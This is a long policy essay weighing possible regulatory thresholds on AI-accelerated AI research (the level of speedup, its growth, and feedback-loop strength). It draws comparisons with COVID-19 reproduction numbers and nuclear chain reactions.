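None of the rules by Davidson, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind sets a binding threshold on the growth of the speedup. The AI Futures Project uses growth to make forecasts, and Anthropic publishes its index to inform the public. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold comes closest, because it requires that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued, but it gives no rate. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity (roughly, how badly they predict text) has improved over time and proposed using this to pace development. A legislator who wanted a growth rule would therefore have to write much of it from scratch, and could define growth in several ways.

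Suppose the rule triggers a warning when the multiple rises by half within six months. If the multiple's excess over 1x doubles every six months, the warning first triggers when the multiple goes from 2x to 3x. If the excess doubles every three months, it triggers sooner, when the multiple goes from 1.2x to 1.8x. But a laboratory with slow, steady growth eventually triggers it too, so the rule is partly a threshold on the level.

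A rule based on the excess is cleaner. It might trigger when the excess doubles in less than six months, and officials could use the same doubling time in the formula to estimate how long they have. But both versions are flawed because the research speedup itself can rise while the pace of research falls. In the earlier example of a slowing laboratory, the excess doubled roughly every 11 months as the pace halved.

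A break in a capability trend avoids this, since it requires actual progress to get faster. Evaluators fit a line to past scores and check whether new models rise above it, without estimating what people could have done unaided. A single break isn't enough to show that the pace keeps growing, though. If a laboratory's scores go from rising 10 points a year to rising 20, and then keep rising at 20, the pace has doubled once and leveled off. A threshold on the level of the pace already covers that. To capture growth, the rule would have to require a second break, with scores then rising by, say, 30 points a year.

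A trend can also appear to break when no company has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of several leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. A chart of the best score by any company could show the same kind of break if a company with a steeper but steady trend overtook the leader, so evaluators would need to test each company separately.

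They would also need inside access, because public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Even with access, the old trend may be a poor baseline. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

### Small bases and new tools

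A rule based only on growth in the excess over 1x would treat a rise from 1.01x to 1.02x the same as a rise from 2x to 3x, because the excess doubles in both cases. If the excess doubles every five months, a laboratory at 1.02x is almost four years from 10x, while one at 3x is 11 months away. A government seems to have little reason to treat the two as equally urgent.

The doubling time is also very uncertain when the starting excess over 1x is small. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a coding uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. If a laboratory began at 1.2x and is now at 2x, the excess has doubled 2.3 times. If it began at 1.04x, the excess has doubled 4.6 times. The lower starting point halves the estimated doubling time, even though few engineers would notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x in their daily work.

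The other difficulty is that the use of almost any successful new tool grows fast at first. Suppose a coding assistant makes whoever uses it 50% more productive and never improves. If the share of staff using it goes 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70%, 90%, 100% in successive quarters, the excess labour uplift goes 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 45%, 50%, doubling three times in a row before it slows. An official who applied the formula after the third doubling, with labour uplift at 1.2x, would expect 10x in about 16 months, but the uplift would level off at 1.5x.

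In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the exponential trends turn out to be S-curves, which start the same way and then flatten, or shortages of energy and chips slow progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. That is fairly weak evidence, since the coding-assistant example shows no flattening until the fifth quarter either. The Decoder also reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which could flatten the curve. But each new model can start its own rollout before the last one has finished, and a series of S-curves can keep total growth going for a long time.

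Defenders of a growth threshold can deal with small bases by adding a minimum level, which the formula helps to choose. Suppose a government wants 12 months' notice of 10x and thinks the excess is unlikely to double faster than every 2.5 months. Twelve months is 4.8 doublings, so the minimum should be about 1.3x. Below that, even a laboratory growing this fast is more than a year from 10x. If the rule applied to labour uplift, a minimum of 1.3x would still let the coding assistant trigger a false alarm, because uplift is growing fast as it passes 1.3x. A minimum above 1.5x would prevent the alarm but give less notice if the growth turned out to be real.

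Requiring growth to persist over several readings mainly guards against a single odd result. It guards less well against growth caused by a tool's rollout, which can last for several readings, as the coding assistant's did. Evaluators might do better to follow a fixed group of employees who already use AI for nearly everything, because the spread of the tools can no longer explain their gains. Requiring persistence also delays the warning when readings are far apart. If readings are six months apart and the excess over 1x doubles every 2.5 months, a laboratory at 1.1x on the first reading would be at 1.5x on the second and 3.8x on the third. A rule that waited for two consecutive rises would trigger at the third reading, less than five months before the laboratory reached 10x, so a government that wants persistence would need readings every month or two.

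## The case for a threshold on whether returns exceed one

Of the three measures, only the returns to research distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from one that depends on continued investment. A threshold on the level of speedup would treat two companies that had each doubled their pace of research alike, even if only one company's acceleration was self-sustaining, and a threshold on growth might do the same.

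Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a practical reason to care whether loop strength exceeds one. Most proposals for governing AI focus on computing hardware, such as by tracking who holds chips or requiring safety tests for models trained with a lot of compute. While loop strength is below one, halting the growth of staff and chips eventually slows research. Once it exceeds one, research can keep accelerating on the chips a company already owns, so a government that wants to slow it has to influence what happens inside the lab.

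Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold at one differently, by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. For the growth equation used here, his ratio is λε/β, which is L. He concludes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of self-amplification. The earlier examples showed fast progress with a weak loop, but a loop with a strength just above one can also work too slowly for anyone to notice. In the earlier example of a laboratory at 2x with fixed inputs, the pace doubled in 2.3 years at a loop strength of 1.2. At 1.05, doubling would take about nine years.

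That last figure is also a reason not to treat returns crossing one as an emergency. A feedback loop whose returns have only just passed one leaves plenty of time, unless it keeps getting stronger.

### The three terms

Cunningham and colleagues write that estimating loop strength, tracking it, and extrapolating when it might cross one is "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. They express the condition as a product:

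**returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1**

Each response is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the two responses gives ε, the feed-through from software to research effort in the growth equation, so the whole product is loop strength.

Returns to research, called r in the earlier sections, are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort as the average growth rate of researchers, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, weighted by the company's spending on each.

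The response of research effort to AI capability is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve. A new model might score higher on every test and still add little if research is held up by something the model can't do. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest term to measure because it requires understanding how AI capabilities turn into research, and the science of that is at an early stage.

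The response of capability to software efficiency is how much models improve when software uses the same amount of compute more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute, so they can use existing studies of how capability rises with compute. They regard this response as the best-measured term, but they also cite evidence that some software gains are larger at larger scales, in which case the assumption fails.

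The terms multiply because each step acts on the result of the step before. Suppose that doubling software efficiency adds four points to a model's capability score, and that each point adds 10% to research effort. Effort then rises by 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), or 0.55 of a doubling. If returns to research are 1.5, the extra effort eventually produces about 0.83 (0.55 × 1.5) of another doubling of efficiency. If better models did not increase research effort, the product would be zero, however high the other terms were.

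To see why one is the dividing line, suppose a company permanently expands by enough to gain one extra doubling of software efficiency. At a loop strength of 0.5, the better software leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, so the total approaches two doublings. At 1.2, the successive gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 doublings and so on, and their total has no limit.

"No limit" applies only while the terms stay as they are, and it needn't mean that capability becomes infinite on some date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential for as long as the process lasts without ever becoming infinite. A government would still have to deal with progress that keeps getting faster.

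The three-term condition leaves out money. Better AI also earns revenue and attracts investment, which pay for more chips and data, so some of what looks like outside input is part of a slower loop. In a fuller version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the sum exceeds one. A software loop of 0.6 and economic loops totalling 0.5 would meet this condition, but a threshold on the software loop alone would miss it. A freeze on chip purchases would break most of the economic loop, however, so the software loop is still the right measure for deciding whether a freeze would work.

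### Returns to research when people still do the research

People often use "returns above one" to mean that r is above one, but sometimes they mean that loop strength is above one. These two quantities can differ greatly. Eth and Davidson use r to work out what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

In one toy model of returns to research, a laboratory's chips run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need one and a half months, so progress is speeding up.

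Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the number of researchers doubles each time, so the outcome depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as many papers as the one before. If the number of papers needed triples at each step, r is about 0.63, and if it rises by half, r is about 1.7.

Ord derives the same threshold from the growth equation, assuming that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute. Under that assumption, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort (ε = 1), so loop strength equals r.

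No laboratory has worked like that so far. Forethought cites a central estimate of r above one for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Image classifiers became much more efficient over that decade, but a better classifier doesn't write research code or design experiments. Feed-through and loop strength were therefore both close to zero, and the field kept up its progress by adding people and chips. An alarm set on r alone could have gone off in 2012 and stayed on ever since, even though there has been no self-sustaining acceleration.

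The same feature makes r useful for forecasting. Eth and Davidson point out that researchers can estimate it before AI automates research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human effort. But the estimate may not hold once AI does automate research. Software has improved during a long expansion of computing power, and returns could be lower with hardware held fixed. Returns must also fall eventually, because more research would achieve nothing once software reached the physical limit of what a given computer can do.

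Loop strength is therefore the better choice for an alarm about the present. The higher the returns to research, r, the less automation the loop needs to sustain itself. With r at 1.2, a doubling of software efficiency would have to raise research effort by 0.83 of a doubling, compared with a third of a doubling with r at 3.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Both r and L treat research effort as a single quantity, which means that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because, taken literally, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

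His model divides AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much research a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency, though in ordinary usage it would be called capability.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 100. If AI learns to do more kinds of task but gets no more efficient, the laboratory's capacity can never exceed that of 200 people, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Now suppose AI gets more efficient but can do only 80% of the tasks. The 100 people can then concentrate on the other 20%, but if research requires every task in fixed proportions, capacity can't exceed that of 500 people, however efficient AI becomes. AI would have to learn half of the remaining tasks to double that limit.

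Efficiency adds AI researchers, and capability raises the ceiling on what they can achieve, so neither can replace the other. Tadepalli derives a separate condition for each:

- **Efficiency returns:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability returns:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

A 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The term σ lies between zero and one and measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Efficiency returns are close to Eth and Davidson's r. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles.

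In the long run, the lower of the two governs. A company with efficiency returns of 0.8 and capability returns of 3 would eventually slow down, even though its models were rapidly learning new research tasks. An evaluator who looked at only one of the conditions would overestimate the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration. (Both held in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, which is less often than either held by itself.)

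Eth and Davidson start from full automation. Tadepalli's conditions instead depend on how quickly automation spreads, which evaluators can observe while people still work in the laboratory. But his conditions describe the long run, so meeting them doesn't establish that research is accelerating this year.

Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to rule out a self-sustaining acceleration should keep efficiency returns at or below one. Each doubling of cumulative research would then at most double efficiency, and in his model no improvement in capability could make up for that. He prefers this target because efficiency returns are probably lower than capability returns, and restricting capability would not affect the long-run acceleration until capability returns fell below efficiency returns. On his central estimate, efficiency returns would only need to fall by about 6% to reach one.

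The suggestion is attractive in theory but would be hard to turn into a rule. Efficiency returns are a ratio, and a company could temporarily lower the measured ratio by hiring faster, because new staff count as research input immediately but their discoveries come later. Limiting the yearly growth of efficiency directly would prevent this, but regulators would have to decide how much growth is compatible with returns of one. Such a limit would also hurt customers, who benefit when models get cheaper to run.

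Measurement problems could also undermine the cap. AI that became better than any person at choosing research directions would count as more efficient in Tadepalli's model, but an evaluator who tracked only the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score could easily miss that improvement. Tadepalli also warns that the model leaves out chips for experiments and doesn't suit fully automated research, so a cap that works in the model may not work in a laboratory.

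### Whether it happens and how soon

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that in the standard growth model, the returns to research (r) decide whether a takeoff happens, while the speedup that AI provides today mostly decides how far away it is. This limits the use of any threshold on returns, because an official who knows only that r is above one doesn't know whether to expect a takeoff this year or in ten years.

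In a simplified case where human and AI researchers are interchangeable and research needs nothing else, feed-through equals AI's share of research effort. If AI does half the work, making AI 1% more efficient raises total effort by 0.5%. Loop strength therefore reaches one when AI's share reaches 1/r. The table gives the corresponding uplift and speedup, with λ at 0.5.

| Returns to research (r) | AI's share of effort when L reaches one | Labour uplift at that point | Research speedup at that point |
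|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never below 100% | no crossing | no crossing |
| 1.2 | 83% | 6x | 2.4x |
| 1.6 | 63% | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 3 | 33% | 1.5x | 1.2x |

An alarm set at a 2x research speedup would go off before the crossing if r were 1.2 and after it if r were 1.6. Anyone who wants a threshold on the speedup therefore still needs a view on r to interpret it.

Kwa has argued that nobody can rule out the combination of a 2x speedup and an r of 1.6, which would mean that takeoff had already begun. By the table's figures, that is correct if the 2x is a research speedup, but not if it is a labour uplift, which would need to be 2.7x. In either case, real laboratories would probably need more than the table suggests, because AI can't yet do every research task and experiments require chips as well as researchers.

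Supporters of a threshold on loop strength can reply that L already accounts for how much AI contributes, since feed-through rises as AI takes over more of the work. This answers Kwa's point about r, but only part of his point about timing. An official would also need to know the pace, because the 2x and 10x laboratories in the earlier example had the same loop strength but very different amounts of time left.

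A value below one wouldn't guarantee safety, either. Forethought describes a case in which AI already does all the research, r is 0.7, no new chips are added and software first doubles in a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year without ever triggering a threshold at one.

### Acting on a number that nobody observes

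The usual objection to this threshold is that officials can't act on an inferred parameter. An agency can check a benchmark score or the date a model finished training, but loop strength has to be calculated from an equation, and a company that dislikes the result can dispute the equation or any of its three terms. If the true value is close to one, ordinary errors could put the estimate on either side.

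One reply is that the estimate needs fairly ordinary inputs. Cunningham and colleagues mostly want accounting data from companies, such as spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, along with the compute used for each model. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Eth and Davidson propose that companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted third parties. These measures would give the agency and the company the same figures to argue over, though the estimate would still be imprecise.

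An agency may not need a precise estimate, because it could require a company to show that its loop strength is below one even on generous assumptions. With Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other terms, loop strength exceeds one if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be above the threshold if the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive than the older one did. If the company's most optimistic teams put the gain at 3%, the agency could probably wait until the next model to check again.

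The comparison would have to use recent models, because an average over several years could stay below 15% even if the latest models were above it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

Loop strength can also help an agency choose a remedy, even if it isn't the trigger. Burtsev's threshold depends on how much of each gain survives review, testing and training to improve the next round of research, not on how long the round takes. Requiring people to check every change AI proposes might therefore bring loop strength below one, if checking became a bottleneck. A mandatory wait before using a new model, like the one Amodei recommends, would only slow the loop.

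Slowing the feedback loop could still help a lot. In Burtsev's model, if loop strength is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to come back as better research, the effect of an extra gain can't double faster than about every ten months, however many people and chips the company adds. Adding 90 days to that delay would raise the minimum doubling time to about 15 months.

A harder problem for a regulator is deciding whose loop to measure. Companies copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools. Burtsev shows that each company can be below one by itself while the industry as a whole is above it. For example, if each of two similar companies had a loop strength of 0.7 from its own improvements and gained another 0.4 from the other's, the pair would have a loop strength of 1.1. An auditor who counted only one company's own improvements would report that it was safely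 below the threshold. Licensing rules that apply company by company would have the same problem unless somebody estimated how much the companies learn from each other.

The people who have done the most to develop this idea mostly don't propose it as a legal trigger. Cunningham and colleagues want to forecast when loop strength will cross one, so that a government could act beforehand. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to having protective measures in place before software progress exceeds some pace, such as five times the recent rate, and watch for signs that they are approaching that limit. This is a threshold on the level, although they want it because of what could happen afterwards, judging by r.

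## What the reproduction number taught epidemic policy, and how far the comparison holds

Epidemiologists have long used a threshold at one, though it is new to AI policy. In 2020, governments responding to COVID-19 could act on the number of new cases, on how fast that number was growing, or on the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. This choice was much like the one among the level of the research speedup, its growth, and loop strength. Officials chose in public with poor data, and some of the problems they had would probably arise with AI research too.

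### From growth to the reproduction number

The *basic* reproduction number describes a population in which nobody is immune, while the *effective* reproduction number describes the population as it is now. If one case would infect three people with no immunity in the population, and half the population has become immune, the effective number is 1.5. While the effective number stays above one, each generation of infections is larger than the last.

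Health agencies rarely know who infected whom, so they usually infer the number from the growth of cases and the *generation interval*, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Epidemiologists had been using two different formulas for this. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that the formulas differ only in what they assume about how much the interval varies. If it is always the same length, then

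reproduction number = e^(growth rate × generation interval)

because the growth over one interval is the size of one generation relative to the one before. If the interval varies as it does in the simplest epidemic models, with many short intervals and a few very long ones, then

reproduction number = 1 + growth rate × generation interval

Their worked example is the influenza pandemic of 1918. Cases in 45 American cities initially grew at a median rate of 0.20 a day, doubling every three and a half days. A study of Japanese households found that influenza had a mean generation interval of 2.85 days. Multiplying the growth rate by this interval gives 0.57, so the reproduction number is 1.77 by the first formula and 1.57 by the second. Using the actual spread of intervals in those households gives 1.73.

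A disease can grow more slowly than another and still have a higher reproduction number. Wallinga and Lipsitch also discuss hepatitis C, which grew by about 10% a year and took some 20 years to pass from one person to the next. At that rate cases double in seven years, yet the reproduction number is 2.9 by one formula and 6.8 by the other. Hepatitis C spread far more slowly than influenza, but health authorities would have had to prevent a larger share of infections to stop it. The 2x and 10x laboratories with the same loop strength differed in a similar way.

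When cases are flat, the growth rate is zero and both formulas give a reproduction number of exactly one, whatever the generation interval. An epidemiologist can therefore tell whether the number is above or below one from whether cases are rising or falling, as long as few cases come from outside.

### Germany's two measures

In May 2020, Germany's federal and state governments agreed that a district would bring back restrictions if it had more than 50 new cases per 100,000 residents in seven days. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, also published a reproduction number for the whole country, but that number did not automatically trigger restrictions.

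The two measures diverged that June. Germany had been recording fewer than 300 new cases on most days, and the reproduction number was 1.04 on 12 June, according to Avian Flu Diary (2020), a blog that follows disease outbreaks. Then more than 1,300 workers at a meat-processing plant in North Rhine-Westphalia tested positive. DW reported that the four-day reproduction number rose from 1.79 on 20 June to 2.88 on 21 June. The steadier seven-day number rose from 1.55 to 2.03. By 25 June the four-day number had fallen to 0.72, according to investingLive (2020).

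A simplified example shows how this can happen. The four-day figure is roughly the number of cases in the latest four days divided by the number in the four days before. Suppose a country has a steady 300 cases a day, or 1,200 in four days, and one outbreak adds 1,300 cases within a single four-day period. The ratio rises to 2,500/1,200, or about 2.1. Four days later the outbreak is in the denominator, and the ratio falls to 1,200/2,500, or about 0.5, even if nothing has changed elsewhere in the country.

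The Robert Koch Institute warned at the time that local outbreaks strongly affected the reproduction number because national cases were low, as The Journal (2020) reported. The case limit was more useful here because it applied to each district. In Gütersloh, the district of about 360,000 people where the plant was, the limit came to about 180 cases a week, and the outbreak far exceeded it. Across the country, the same limit would have allowed nearly 6,000 cases a day. Restrictions returned locally, and the rest of Germany stayed open.

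In April, an even smaller number of cases had produced a stranger estimate. The Bundestag's *Veröffentlichung des R-Wertes für SARS-CoV-2 in den Bundesländern* (2020) reproduces the daily estimates for each state. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the reproduction number rose from 1.0 to 2.5 in two days, with about ten new cases a day. The 95% interval around 2.5 ran from 1.1 to 4.8, so even a rule requiring the whole interval to be above 1 would have triggered an alarm. On the same day, Bavaria's reproduction number was 0.8, with an estimated 240 new cases.

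In the same document, the federal government told members of parliament that a raised reproduction number was a reason to look more closely but could not justify measures by itself. The reproduction number showed only the trend, and how much the trend mattered depended on the number of cases. A warning threshold based only on growth in the AI research speedup has the same weakness when the speedup is barely above 1x.

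### The United Kingdom's alert levels, and what case counts miss

The United Kingdom tried to combine the measures. In May 2020 the prime minister announced a five-level alert system based mainly on the reproduction number and the number of cases. A government slide showed the alert level as the reproduction number plus the number of infections. Taken literally, that sum would barely reflect the reproduction number, which was near one, while infections were in the tens of thousands. The written definitions made more sense. Level 4, for example, applied when transmission was "high or rising exponentially", so either condition was enough. In practice, the country's chief medical officers decided when to recommend a change, without being bound by a public formula.

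Measuring the reproduction number was also complicated. Official estimates drew on several research groups' models, and *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* describes how statisticians merged their results for England. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* discusses some of these models and concludes that no single measure is enough to guide policy.

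Case counts give a late warning, even though Germany's experience might suggest relying on them alone. *Instantaneous reproduction number and epidemic growth rate for predicting COVID-19 waves* looks back at the first two years of the pandemic in Spain. Both the reproduction number and the growth rate signaled waves of severe illness several weeks before case counts did. This is good evidence that a measure of change can be useful even when it is noisy, although live estimates have some problems that a study done in hindsight avoids.

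### Which is more informative, growth or the reproduction number

Some epidemiologists came to think governments had paid too much attention to the reproduction number. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls the reproduction number an epidemic's strength and the growth rate its speed, and argues that researchers have underrated speed. The growth rate also has a natural threshold, at zero, and people find a doubling time easier to plan with.

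Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, also found that reading growth from a chart of cases avoids fewer assumptions than it seems to. Daily counts are noisy, so an analyst has to smooth them before measuring their slope, and the choice of smoothing can change the answer as much as a modelling assumption would. They showed that estimating the reproduction number also involves a kind of smoothing, in which the generation interval determines how much weight each past day gets.

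Which measure is more useful therefore depends on how well the generation interval is understood. In a simulated epidemic based on Ebola, Parag and colleagues deliberately assumed an interval a third too short. The estimated reproduction number shifted noticeably, while the growth rate calculated from it stayed mostly stable. If the interval is right, the reproduction number is more useful, because an analyst can calculate from it both the growth rate and the share of infections that a government must prevent to stop the epidemic from growing. That share is 1 − 1/(reproduction number), so it is half when the reproduction number is two. Parag and colleagues recommend publishing the reproduction number and the growth rate together with the number of cases, because a reproduction number of one is much more worrying when infections are high than when they are low.

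All of these estimates are also late. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) tested the common methods on simulated epidemics with known reproduction numbers. An infected person may take days to feel ill, get tested and appear in the statistics, so today's count describes transmission some time ago. The latest infections are also missing from the count, which makes a growing epidemic look as if it is slowing. Analysts can correct for both problems, but only by assuming how long the delays are. To deal with the missing cases, the Robert Koch Institute left the latest three days out of its state estimates.

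They also found that an error in the generation interval distorts the estimated reproduction number least when the true value is near one, where policy most needs accuracy. Missed cases have little effect on the central estimate if surveillance always catches the same share. But if testing expands, the estimate can rise even when transmission hasn't. Gostic and colleagues warn that many tools leave out some sources of uncertainty, so officials may be sure the number has crossed one when the data are too uncertain to tell.

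Experts still haven't settled how to estimate the reproduction number, even after a pandemic that made it one of the most closely watched statistics. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* reports on a three-day meeting in September 2024 at which researchers and public health staff listed the remaining problems. Loop strength has been studied far less and there is far less data on it, so regulators are unlikely to have a precise estimate they can rely on soon.

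### Translating the terms

Burtsev has applied the comparison to AI research, and calls his version of loop strength a "recursive reproduction number". It doesn't distinguish a basic number from an effective one, but that distinction is easy to add. In an epidemic, the effective number is the basic number times the share of people still susceptible. Loop strength, L, is also a product, with returns to research, r, in place of the basic number.

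| Epidemic | AI research |
|---|---|
| New infections per day | Pace of research |
| Growth rate of infections | Growth rate of the pace |
| Basic reproduction number | Returns to research (r) |
| Share of people still susceptible | How strongly better software raises research effort |
| Effective reproduction number | Loop strength (L) |
| Generation interval | Time for an improvement to come back as better research |
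| Infections caught abroad | Growth of outside inputs |

The last row shows why a weak loop can still matter. Suppose travellers bring 100 infections into a country in each generation, and the effective reproduction number inside the country is 0.56. Those 100 cases cause 56 more, which cause 31 more, and so on, for a total of about 227. The country settles at that number of cases per generation without a self-sustaining epidemic. Imported infections are therefore multiplied by about 2.3, the same factor by which a loop of 0.56 amplified the long-run pace of research when outside inputs kept growing.

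An analyst who mistook the imported cases for local spread would see a steady number of cases and estimate the reproduction number at one instead of 0.56. Evaluators would make the same mistake if they credited the feedback loop with progress that came from hiring or new chips. Epidemiologists can ask patients where they have been, but it's much harder to tell whether a better training method came from a new employee, more experiments or an AI's suggestion.

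The formula for control also applies here. If L is 1.2, a regulator would have to weaken the feedback by 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%, to bring L down to one. That is more useful than knowing only that L is above one, though the regulator would still have to find a measure that weakens the feedback by that much.

### Where the comparison fails

An epidemic with a constant reproduction number above one grows exponentially. If infections double in three and a half days, they double again in the next three and a half, until immunity or changed behaviour slows them. Writing i for new infections per day and g for the pace of research, the two processes are

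di/dt = k × i (epidemic)

dg/dt = β(L − 1) × g² (research with fixed outside inputs)

where k is the epidemic's growth rate. The square makes research accelerate faster than exponentially. An official who planned for AI as if it were an epidemic would expect equal doubling times, when each would in fact be half as long as the last.

The difference comes from the generation interval. A virus doesn't incubate faster when more people are infected, but a laboratory working twice as fast reaches the next improvement in half the time. Some steps in AI research, such as long training runs, may not get shorter, however. In Burtsev's model, a fixed delay limits the growth rate to the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the delay. This is Wallinga and Lipsitch's first formula rearranged, so fast research with a fixed delay behaves much like an epidemic.

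In the earlier example, a laboratory at 10x with a loop strength of 1.2 doubled its pace in about five and a half months, assuming that gains feed back immediately. If gains took six months to feed back, the pace could rise by at most 20% every six months and would need about 23 months to double. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI shortens the development cycle itself, and a regulator may find the length of that cycle easier to observe than loop strength.

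A new disease's effective reproduction number usually starts near its maximum, because almost everyone is susceptible, and falls as people become immune. Loop strength, by contrast, starts near zero and can rise as AI learns to do more of the research. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which uses illustrative values rather than estimates, loop strength starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and then falls below one again as progress gets harder. Because it can rise later, a low early reading is less reassuring for AI than a low basic reproduction number is for a disease.

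Research can run short of inputs too. METR (2026) lists shortages of data, chips and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but finds none of them overwhelming. Unlike the loss of susceptible people, these shortages can sometimes be reversed, for example when a laboratory finds a new source of data. The definition of loop strength also allows it to exceed r, whereas the susceptible share keeps the effective reproduction number below the basic one. Loop strength could exceed r if better software made AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run, because doubling software efficiency could then more than double research effort.

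An epidemic with a reproduction number below one dies out unless cases are imported, but AI research with an equivalent number below one continues because people are still doing it. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, the number never exceeds about 0.18, yet the feedback still shortens the time to a stand-in for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. A health agency can reasonably relax when the reproduction number stays well below one and cases are few, but an AI regulator can't assume that progress will stop.

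The biggest practical problem is that there is no simple way to tell whether loop strength in AI research is above or below one. If few infections come from abroad, rising cases show that an epidemic's reproduction number is above one, even when estimates of the number are imprecise. A rising pace of research doesn't show that loop strength is above one while companies keep adding chips and staff. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the feedback itself, and errors matter just as much near one as anywhere else.

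Measuring the pace is also harder than counting infections. An infection is a distinct event that a test can confirm, and each one counts the same, whereas research progress has no natural unit. Burtsev proposes measuring it by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a given standard of performance. This would be like surveillance that catches a constant share of cases, provided the tasks continued to represent research. They might stop doing so, since an AI laboratory could get much better at the chosen tasks without getting much better at anything else. He also acknowledges that existing data can't be used to estimate separately the two quantities he compares, the strength of the feedback and the rate at which progress gets harder.

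### Nuclear chain reactions

People also compare self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, an idea with much older roots than Burtsev's model. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the term "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, later made the nuclear comparison explicit with the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team added layers of uranium and graphite until the *multiplication factor*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, passed one. At about 1.0006, the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that one more layer, much like those before it, could turn a reaction that dies away into one that grows by itself, and that AI might cross a similar threshold if each improvement led to more than one further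 improvement.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on delay. Fermi's reaction grew slowly because a small share of neutrons, under 1%, emerges seconds or longer after the fission that produces them. If the factor rises far enough above one that the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The nearest equivalent in AI might be improvements that work without training a new model, such as better tools for existing AI researchers. If those improvements alone kept the loop's factor above one, the length of a training run would no longer limit the acceleration.

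Reactor designers faced the same choice of trigger and mostly used more than one. Protection systems on pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, shut the reactor down when power exceeds a set level, and many also do so when power rises too quickly. They don't normally shut it down just because the multiplication factor exceeds one. The factor is one when power is steady, and operators have to take it slightly higher to raise power, so a shutdown at that point would prevent the reactor from starting up. Most power reactors are also designed so that the factor falls as they heat up, which slows a runaway reaction before any alarm sounds. Nobody has designed a similar brake for AI research, although a fixed stock of chips or a shortage of good ideas might slow it.

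## Whether each quantity can be measured in time

Estimates of how much AI sped up technical work in 2026 range from 1.4x to 12x. Some of that spread is error, but much of it comes from measuring different things. A government that bases a warning on any of the three quantities has to decide which estimates to use, and the more reliable ones tend to arrive late.

### Reading the level

Surveys give the quickest results. METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026 how much AI helped them, and published the answers in May. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

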